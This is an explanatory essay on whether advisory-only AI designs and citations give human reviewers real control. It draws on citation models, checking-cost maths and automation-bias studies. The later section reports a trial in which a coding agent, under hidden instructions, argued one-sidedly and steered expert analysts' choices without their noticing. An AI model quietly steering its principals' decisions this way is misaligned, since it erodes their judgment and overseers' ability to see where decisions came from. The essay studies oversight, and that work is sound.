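# Do advisory-only AI designs and source citations keep human reviewers in meaningful control?

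## What are advisory-only designs and source citations meant to achieve?

In an advisory-only design, an AI system may inform or recommend but has no power to decide or act. A human reviewer must accept, change or reject each output before it takes effect. Such systems advise on medical diagnoses, job applicants, benefit claims and criminal suspects. Many also cite the sources behind their statements so that the reviewer can look them up. AI systems make mistakes, some of which harm people, and both features are meant to ensure that someone notices those mistakes and answers for them.

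CHI, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction, is a recent example from academic publishing. It received 6,730 complete submissions for its 2026 edition. For the 2027 edition, the organisers announced a pilot of several AI-assisted and automated tools, which Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe to submitting authors in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*. Grootjen and Matviienko (2026), in *Insights Into the Program Committee*, count six papers chairs, 57 subcommunity chairs and 642 associate chairs in charge of the process. One associate chair manages each paper in full review and collects three outside reviews. Each associate chair handles about 15 papers, according to CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process*.

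The tools do different jobs. A completeness checker looks for missing information, such as an invalid researcher identifier, and sends its report to the authors, who get a short time to fix the problem. A matching tool compares each paper's topic descriptors with reviewers' registered expertise and suggests three reviewers to the associate chair, who may accept or replace them. A screening tool flags papers that may deserve a desk rejection (rejection without outside review, for instance because the text is unfinished or reveals who wrote it), and the chairs check the flagged papers. A rubric tool writes a report on a paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. According to the conference's process page, associate chairs read that report beside the paper when deciding whether to send it to full review, but Cox and colleagues list the rubric tool as not in use for CHI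 2027 peer review.

The organisers of the CHI conference promise that no AI system decides whether to accept or reject a paper. They argue that the tools are still worth using because people and machines miss different things. As an example, they cite the company GPTZero, which found references to apparently non-existent publications in papers that had passed human review at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They also concede that it is not enough to say there is a "human in the loop". Human involvement protects authors, they write, only if it is clear what the system produces, who sees it, what those people should do with it, and what happens when they disagree.

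Advisory-only designs are meant to ensure that a person still makes the decision, so the chair rejects the paper or the doctor makes the diagnosis, and the software only helps. Source citations are meant to let that person verify the software's output without redoing all its work. Each depends on the other, because a reviewer with full authority can still only trust an output or guess if there is no practical way to check it, and being able to check everything gives the reviewer no control without the power to reject anything.

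### From evidence to drafted decision

"Advisory" covers a wide range of formats. The table lists them from least to most directive, using the example of an officer who has to decide a disability benefit claim with the help of an AI system.

| Format | What the officer sees | What remains for the officer to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence only | The medical letters and work records that bear on the claim | Weigh them and reach a decision |
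| Arguments for each option | A case for granting the claim and a case for refusing it | Judge which case is stronger |
| Recommendation | "Refuse", perhaps with a confidence score | Agree or disagree |
| Recommendation with an AI-written explanation | "Refuse", with a paragraph of reasons | Agree or disagree, having read the case for one side |
| Drafted decision | A finished refusal letter | Sign it, edit it or send it back |

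A recommendation puts forward one option. An evidence-only design, which some papers call hypothesis-driven, gives the reviewer evidence to weigh without recommending an option. An AI-written explanation is the system's own prose account of why its output is right, so it comes from the same source as the recommendation it supports. In all five formats the claim stays open until the officer acts, and an organisation could truthfully tell the claimant that a human made the decision. But an officer who weighs the letters does much more of the deciding than one who signs the refusal.

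CHI's tools fall at several points on this range. The completeness report is close to evidence only, since an identifier is either valid or invalid. The list of three reviewers is a recommendation. The rubric report, as the process page describes it, is close to a recommendation with an explanation.

Even the top row of the table involves some machine judgment, because something had to select the letters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), makes this point about decision-support systems in general. Such systems work out which data are relevant and draw inferences from them before anything reaches the screen, so the reviewer starts from a series of steps that the software has already taken. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, stops short of classing these systems as automated decision-making.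 It does argue that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has become equivalent to an automated one. Some writers call this "quasi-automation". Where reviewers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it ran autonomously and to build their oversight accordingly. (What the law requires of the human's part is a separate matter.)

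The behaviour behind this concern is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching for evidence oneself. One remedy, a judge-first procedure, keeps the same format but has the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the AI output. Researchers class this as a kind of cognitive forcing, a family of interface rules that make people think before they can rely on the AI.

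### Links, passages and quotations

Citations also differ in how directly they lead to the evidence. Suppose the system tells the benefits officer that a claimant can walk 200 metres unaided, based on one sentence in a forty-page medical file. A document link opens the file at page one, and the officer has to find the sentence. A passage-level citation shows or opens the exact passage said to support the claim. The most immediate kind prints the quoted text beside the claim, so the officer can check it at a glance. But less searching also means less incidental reading, so an officer who reads only the quotation will miss a later letter reporting a fall that they might have found by leafing through the file.

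Language models learned to cite sources partly to help the people who graded them. OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could use the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the model a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, find phrases, scroll and quote. When the model quoted a passage, the program stored it with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model used the stored passages to write an answer to the question.

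The extracts made answers easier to grade during training. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons in which a person looked at two answers to the same question and marked which was better, with factual accuracy as one of the criteria. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of any topic. Without references, each grader would have had to research the topic alone, which Nakano and colleagues call difficult and subjective, and which often takes expertise even with a search engine. The references allowed graders to check answers against the extracts instead.

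Graders preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of humans using the same browser 56% of the time. A different group of graders preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures show that people liked the answers, but not that citations helped anyone catch a wrong one. Graders in the Reddit comparison did not see the references, because Nakano and colleagues had removed them to keep the comparison fair. Although the model collected sources, only 75% of its answers were true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract popular misconceptions.

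DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, followed a few months later. It printed a short verbatim quotation with each claim. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) argued that a specific quotation lets people check a claim faster and more precisely than a link to a whole page, which was the only support Google's LaMDA gave for its answers at the time. While GopherCite was quoting, the software restricted it to text that occurred word for word in the retrieved document, so it could not make up a quotation, though it could still pick a misleading one.

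Human raters judged whether each response was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Raters who needed any further information had to mark the answer as unsupported. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When it declined to answer the roughly one-third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

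"Supported" is a narrower achievement than it may seem, and Menick and colleagues are frank about this. Writing *c* for the retrieved documents, they describe the model's output like this:

P(answer, evidence | question, *c*) = P(answer | question, *c*) × P(evidence | answer, question, *c*)

GopherCite first wrote an answer with the documents in view, then chose a quotation to go with it. This method doesn't guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model gave that answer, so a reviewer can treat the citation as evidence about the claim but not as a record of the model's reasoning. A claim can also be false even when the quotation supports it, because GopherCite treated whatever documents the search engine returned as reliable and sometimes selected misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

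The raters in these projects were also unusual, since their whole job was checking. DeepMind kept only contractors whose preferences matched the researchers' on at least 85% of a test set, and the raters saw the quotation with every item. A benefits officer or an associate chair has other work to do and may never look at the source.

### What counts as control

Advisory-only designs and source citations are both attempts at what many writers call meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the usual answer to critics was to keep a person "in" or "on" the loop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes how that answer came to look too weak, because a person supervising a system that runs at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities may be present and still have no effect.

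For a reviewer of AI outputs, meaningful control comes down to four conditions:

1. The reviewer sees the relevant evidence.
2. The reviewer forms a judgment that depends on that evidence.
3. The reviewer has the time and the authority to reject the output.
4. The reviewer can account for the result.

The second condition is the easiest to overlook. An officer who would have signed the refusal whatever the medical letters contained has not met it, even if the refusal is correct. The third can fail in ways a job description does not show. The EDPS notes that people hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Sometimes reviewers have no authority to intervene. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students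 received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) put the requirement more abstractly. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they draw on guidance control, an idea from the free-will debate, to set two conditions. The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats this as a matter of degree: the more readily the system's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons, the better it tracks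 them. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who designs or uses it. The account began with autonomous machines, but *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, applies it to clinical decision support, where the software advises and the physician decides.

The benefits office example shows how the two accounts fit together if we treat the software, the officer and the office's procedures as one system. If a new letter shows that the claimant's condition has worsened, and the letter changes the outcome, the system is tracking a reason that matters. The first three conditions on the list allow the officer to change the outcome when the software has missed the letter. The fourth is closer to tracing, because we can trace the refusal to a person who can account for it.

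The four conditions don't fully match Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account because they are stricter about the reviewer. On a plain reading of that account, the person who understands the system could be its designer, and good software alone could make the system track reasons well. An office might then satisfy the account while its officer signs everything unread. The four conditions rule this out because an advisory-only design relies on the reviewer as its safeguard.

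### Counting what reviewers catch

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding things that human oversight can achieve: a person can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Advisory-only designs with source citations are meant at least to help reviewers detect errors, and three rates describe how well reviewers do this.

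A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs they reject, and their false rejection rate is the share of correct AI outputs they reject. Their override rate is the share of all outputs they reject. In a hypothetical set of 400 cases, the AI is wrong in 20. Reviewers A and B each see all 400 cases, and each rejects 20 outputs.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 5 | 18 |
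| Correct outputs rejected (of 380) | 15 | 2 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 25% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 15 | 2 |

A and B have the same override rate, but A let through 15 errors and B only two. A also rejected 15 correct outputs. Someone who rejected 20 cases at random would also have a 5% override rate and would catch one error on average.

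Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Reviewer A does both, so telling A to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. It would only change A's evidence threshold, which is how much evidence A needs before approving an output (signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, calls this the criterion). A reviewer with a higher threshold rejects more outputs, both right and wrong. B's advantage is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

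The override rate is still the easiest of the three to obtain, because it requires only a log of approvals and rejections. To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to find out which 20 of the 400 outputs were wrong, including the ones the reviewer approved.

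## How does a reviewer decide whether to check an AI output?

Suppose 20 of the 400 outputs a reviewer has to approve are wrong, and the reviewer doesn't know which. Checking all of them would catch most of the errors, but 380 of the checks would turn up nothing, and every check takes time away from other work. Many researchers therefore treat checking as a trade-off between the errors it might catch and the time it takes. The idea is older than current AI systems. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models of how people monitor machines, which assume that operators choose what to look at based on the expected value of the information and the effort needed to get it.

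### Is the check worth the time?

In the simplest version, a reviewer gains from checking when

p × L > c

where p is the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the output is wrong, L is the loss the reviewer would bear from approving a wrong output, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a benefits officer believes that 5% of the system's claims about medical files are wrong, and that each error that gets through will take the officer 60 minutes to fix. Checking a claim would then save an average of 3 minutes of rework (5% of 60). The check is worthwhile if the citation opens the exact passage, which takes 1.5 minutes to read, but not if it opens a forty-page file in which finding the right sentence takes 4 minutes.

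A citation makes checking quicker, but it may also make the claim look more trustworthy and checking seem less necessary. If the citation lowers the officer's estimate of p to 2%, the benefit of checking falls to 1.2 minutes, and even the 1.5-minute look is no longer worthwhile.

Skipping the check is sensible if claims with citations are wrong only 2% of the time. If the true rate is still 5%, the officer loses 1.5 minutes per claim on average by skipping and won't notice until the rework arrives. The officer would need to check 149 claims in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is 2% or less, by the standard statistical formula that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI drafts. An officer who has stopped opening the passages will never collect that evidence or find the errors that would raise p again.

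The model also leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, L covers only the reviewer's own loss. A wrongly refused claimant might go months without income, but that affects the officer's decision to check only if the officer cares about it or the office holds the officer accountable for it. Second, the model assumes that a check always finds the error. If reading the passage would expose only half of the errors, the benefit of checking at p = 5% falls from 3 minutes to 1.5, which is exactly how long the reading takes.

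Reviewers can also choose how long to check. Lijo treats checking as a search, in which a longer look has a better chance of finding an error. The best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q†)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, q is the believed error rate, and q† is the rate below which checking doesn't pay. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes, which puts q† at about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, a reviewer who knows this should check each draft for about 9 minutes and will let an error through in 0.85% of them. A reviewer who wrongly believes the rate is 2% will check for about 4 minutes and let errors through in 2.1%.

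In this model, a sensible reviewer checks less as the AI improves. The work gets faster, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same until the AI is good enough that the reviewer stops checking altogether. Making checking easier does reduce that share. These are predictions. Lijo tested some of them, but only on AI reviewers. Compared with when it had the true error rate, an AI reviewer whose instructions understated the rate tenfold checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

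### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Better evidence about people comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the error.

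The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. This roughly fits the cost account, since a small maze is easy to solve without help and the route saves little effort, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in the 25 by 25 mazes. Participants who got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. The list contains the same information as the highlighted route but is tedious to follow. When the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as expected if people respond to L.

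These studies varied c and L but tried to hold p constant. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, gave no feedback during the main task, and avoided anything else known to affect trust. The studies are therefore good evidence that people check more when checking takes less effort, but they don't show whether the reassuring look of a citation cancels that gain. Reviewers also had an advantage in the maze tasks, because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake.

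In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They collected 29 results from published studies and asked in which of them a person with an AI did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. Of the other 24, the pair did better in only three, and in those three people did just as well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

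The explanations that failed mostly showed which features had influenced the AI. For example, a system that classes a film review as positive might highlight its praise for the special effects, but the review may still end by calling the film terrible. By contrast, a passage from a trusted source that names Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace is enough to check an AI's answer about where he was born.

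That second case closely resembles a passage-level citation, but it works as much because of the question asked as because of the format. Fok and Weld point out that a highlighted route proves that an exit is reachable, but a person would also need to see the routes to the other exits to verify that it is the nearest. The benefits officer has the same problem. A quotation lets the officer check whether a doctor wrote that the claimant can walk 200 metres, but not whether a later letter contradicts the doctor or whether the claimant qualifies. Checking those takes almost as much work as reading the file.

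### When the AI is confident

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which p varied from case to case. The researchers asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, drawn from Wikipedia material, and paid them for accuracy. Beside each statement, participants saw a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true. The experiment ran in mid-2024, when GPT-4o was a leading model.

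Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, because a search is less likely to change the answer when the AI rates a statement almost certainly true.

When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than they would have done by following it. They gave its predictions too little weight, even though they were doing less research of their own. Agarwal and colleagues trace most of this to participants' overconfidence in their own information; the drop in effort did much less harm. Of the statements that participants marked as definitely true, 16% were false. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting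 the underweighting of the AI.

Reviewers who check less don't necessarily approve more. These participants often looked briefly, trusted what they found too much, and rejected correct predictions. Professionals may differ. An earlier study of radiologists by some of the same researchers found the reverse pattern, with doctors judging their own information reasonably well but trusting the AI too little.

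People did improve accuracy when the AI was unsure. When it gave a probability of 50%, they got 62% of statements right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People add less when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, gets 86.4% of the statements right by itself, and that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people saw its assessments and made every final decision. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the newer model's stated probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

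### Separating skill from suspicion

Rejecting more outputs and telling right from wrong are different things, and signal detection theory offers a way to measure them separately. Imagine giving every output a score for how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. Wrong outputs score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer also needs a cut-off above which to reject. Its usual symbol is c, but since c already stands for cost here, we can call it k. With H as the catch rate and F as the false rejection rate,

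d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

k = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A lower k means that the reviewer needs less evidence of error before rejecting, or in other words demands more evidence before approving.

In the earlier example, Reviewer A, who caught 5 of the 20 errors, has a d′ of about 1.1. Reviewer B, who caught 18, has a d′ of about 3.8.

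For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the catch rate from about 60% to 71% and the false rejection rate from about 11% to 17%. If half of the outputs are wrong, overall accuracy rises only from 75% to 77%. The table shows the results for a batch of 400 outputs, 20 of which are wrong.

| Threshold k | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 380) | Overall accuracy |
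| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.96 | 2 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 40 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 65 | 82% |
| 0 | 15 | 86 | 77% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 leads the reviewer to catch two more errors but wrongly reject 25 more correct outputs, so accuracy falls. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss such shifts in the threshold.

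Which row is best depends on how common errors are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard rule to people checking AI-assisted work. Simplified a little, a reviewer should reject an output when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a correct one by a factor of at least

(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

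If 5% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false rejection, the factor is 19 and k is 1.96. A reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible would then catch 2 errors out of 20 and be barely more accurate than someone who approves everything. A k of 0 is justified only if a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false rejection.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious moves them to a lower row of the table, where they catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. Opening a source gives them new evidence, which can raise d′, their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. A higher d′ lets them catch more errors and reject fewer correct outputs at the same time.

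### Not looking, and looking without acting

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation without looking at the evidence against it. In the strong form, the reviewer sees that evidence and follows the recommendation anyway. For example, an officer who approves a refusal without opening the medical letter that contradicts it shows weak automation bias. An officer who reads the letter, notices the contradiction and still approves the refusal shows strong automation bias.

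They cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues as an example of the weak form. In it, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased wrong prescriptions by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. This improved the answer in 29 cases but replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

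It's debatable whether those 38 cases show bias. An expert who is unsure, and who knows that the AI is usually good, may be right to defer and still be unlucky. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the person is. Their example is a loan officer who knows that the AI's training data underrepresent gig workers, but still accepts its high-risk label for an applicant with irregular earnings. This argument works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason for doubt, but it is weaker for the pathologists because it relies partly on hindsight about which answers were wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the AI could have been expected to do better than the person, and the split of 29 to 38 means the experts' policy was only slightly worse than ignoring the AI.

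Klingbeil and colleagues ran a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had judged from the stranger's record that the stranger was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled "AI". The same kind of advice from an expert had no significant effect.

A passage-level citation addresses weak automation bias by making contrary evidence easier to see. It does little for a reviewer who reads the passage and still trusts the machine over it.

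### Rare errors and long queues

Reliable systems are harder to supervise. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and note that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify and when it is usually right. Reliability lowers p, the probability that an output is wrong, so each check has less expected benefit. Reviewers are also more likely to miss the errors that remain, because people are bad at finding rare things.

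Most of the evidence comes from visual search. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images were cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. A majority vote of seven judgments didn't reduce the misses and appeared to increase them slightly. If each person is more likely than not to miss the target, a majority is even more likely to miss it, so adding a second and third reviewer doesn't correct a bias they all share.

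Experts miss rare targets too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening, found that when only 1% of cases had cancer, clinicians missed cancers that they caught when half of the cases did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a study of airport baggage screening, points to two causes. People searching for rare targets raise their threshold for reporting one, so both hits and false alarms fall, and they look at fewer objects before deciding that nothing is there. The higher threshold is largely consistent with the formula above, and the breast cancer study calls it probably adaptive in most natural settings, but it becomes dangerous when a rare miss does serious harm. The shorter search is worse for a reviewer because the reviewer also sees less of the evidence.

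None of these people were checking AI outputs, and spotting a tumour is different from comparing a sentence with its source. The analogy is still a reasonable warning, especially for reviewers who skim a page for anything that looks odd.

There is less evidence about long queues. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, mentions in passing that research on humans finds detection gets worse as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, a pattern called the vigilance decrement. Participants in the fact-checking experiment sped up with little effect on their accuracy, but they checked only 30 or 40 statements and saw the right answer after each one.

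A queue can also discourage checking by reviewers who aren't tired. At 1.5 minutes per passage, an officer with 100 cited claims a day would need two and a half hours to open all the passages. If the office allows only one hour, the officer has to leave 60 of them unopened. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude such cases from automation bias, because a reviewer with an unreasonable workload has no practical access to the evidence.

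## If the AI only recommends, does the person still decide?

An officer with no time to open the file will approve the system's output under almost any design, so the advisory format gets a fairer test when the reviewer has the evidence, skill and authority to disagree. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert working with it makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, tested that assumption in a randomised trial and published the results in October 2026.

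### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (estimating what effect something had) to evaluate an advisory service for farms. The client was a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst worked on synthetic data with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and had to deliver an estimate and a recommendation.

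On the way there, the analyst had to make four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options for these and for the recommendation itself:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare their levels directly, adjusting for other differences |
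| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each of the first four rows. But according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. For example, if the advice helped large farms most, weighting farms by production would give a higher figure than counting them equally.

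For each analyst and each of the five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account, it was also told not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's position in advance.

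On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had picked that option, so they would have matched it 50% of the time if the agent had no influence. An 86% match rate means that analysts chose a given option in about 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the other one. The difference is 72 percentage points, which is the estimate Herdagdelen and colleagues report. So at least 72 in every 100 decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

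Many of the analysts probably had no prior view. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when it agreed.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. An agent that favoured rolling out the service raised the share of analysts who recommended doing so by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 50 people, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −1 to 35 points, which includes both no effect and a large one.

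The agent's advice also affected the final recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst who ignored the agent's advice about the programme's future could therefore still make the recommendation that its earlier advice had produced, and present it as a straightforward reading of the numbers.

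### Deference without a right answer

The trial measures deference, meaning how far the person's decision depended on the agent's preference. The 86% is not an error rate, and the trial can't provide a catch rate or a measure of overreliance, because both options were defensible and the agent's was right as often as the other one. An analyst who measured yield per hectare because the agent argued for it made a reasonable choice, and would have made another reasonable choice if the coin had landed differently.

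Deference of this kind can be reasonable. An analyst who has no preference between two sound methods loses nothing by taking a suggestion, as people often do from colleagues, and switching sides can be a sensible response to a good argument. But the agent would have argued just as well for the other option, and the analyst heard only one case. KIberblick quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent had influence by "making the case for only one option".

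The board also has more at stake than the analyst. It hired someone to exercise judgment when the data are inconclusive, and on most of these questions it got the result of a coin flip. The analysts saw the relevant data and had full authority to overrule the agent, so they met two of the conditions for meaningful control. But they mostly lacked a judgment of their own for the outcome to depend on.

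The analysts' accounts of their work didn't reveal this. When the researchers later asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had done. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

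The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because people asked why they chose a method will give reasons, and someone persuaded by an argument will naturally give the argument and leave out its source. Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, an organisation that relies on written justifications can't tell from a fluent, accurate rationale whether the person who signed it weighed the alternatives. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them.

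### How much weight the trial can bear

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 of the 50 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The delay matters little for the 86% figure, because it is a simple count and is too far from 50% to be explained by the choice of method. The claim that the coin flips predicted 82% of recommendations is weaker because the registered plan never included that analysis.

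The instruction to favour one side is a more serious limit of the trial. An ordinary agent might set out both options, which would give people less to defer to. But when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. The trial therefore understated one risk of normal use. Its coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, whereas a model's own defaults would push them all the same way, so a manager who asked three analysts for independent opinions might get the same one from each. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), relays the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could arrive at a false consensus.

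The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. An agronomist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity. The trial also covered only one task, and Anthropic was studying its own product, although the finding is not favorable to it.

The analysts who used AI also seem to have done better work than eleven other participants who did the analysis without it. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code (about 6 of 11), against 6% of those done with it (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. 新智元 describes the 11 as having chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap the agent caused. The results do fit the idea that an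 agent can remove plain mistakes from an analysis while taking over its judgment calls. A supervisor who looks only for mistakes would not notice that the agent had taken over those decisions.

### When the advice is biased or bad

Other experiments use an AI with an indefensible bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations with a simulated AI. The candidates being compared were equally qualified, but their names and other résumé details signalled different races. Participants who had no AI recommendations, or recommendations without a racial bias, selected the groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

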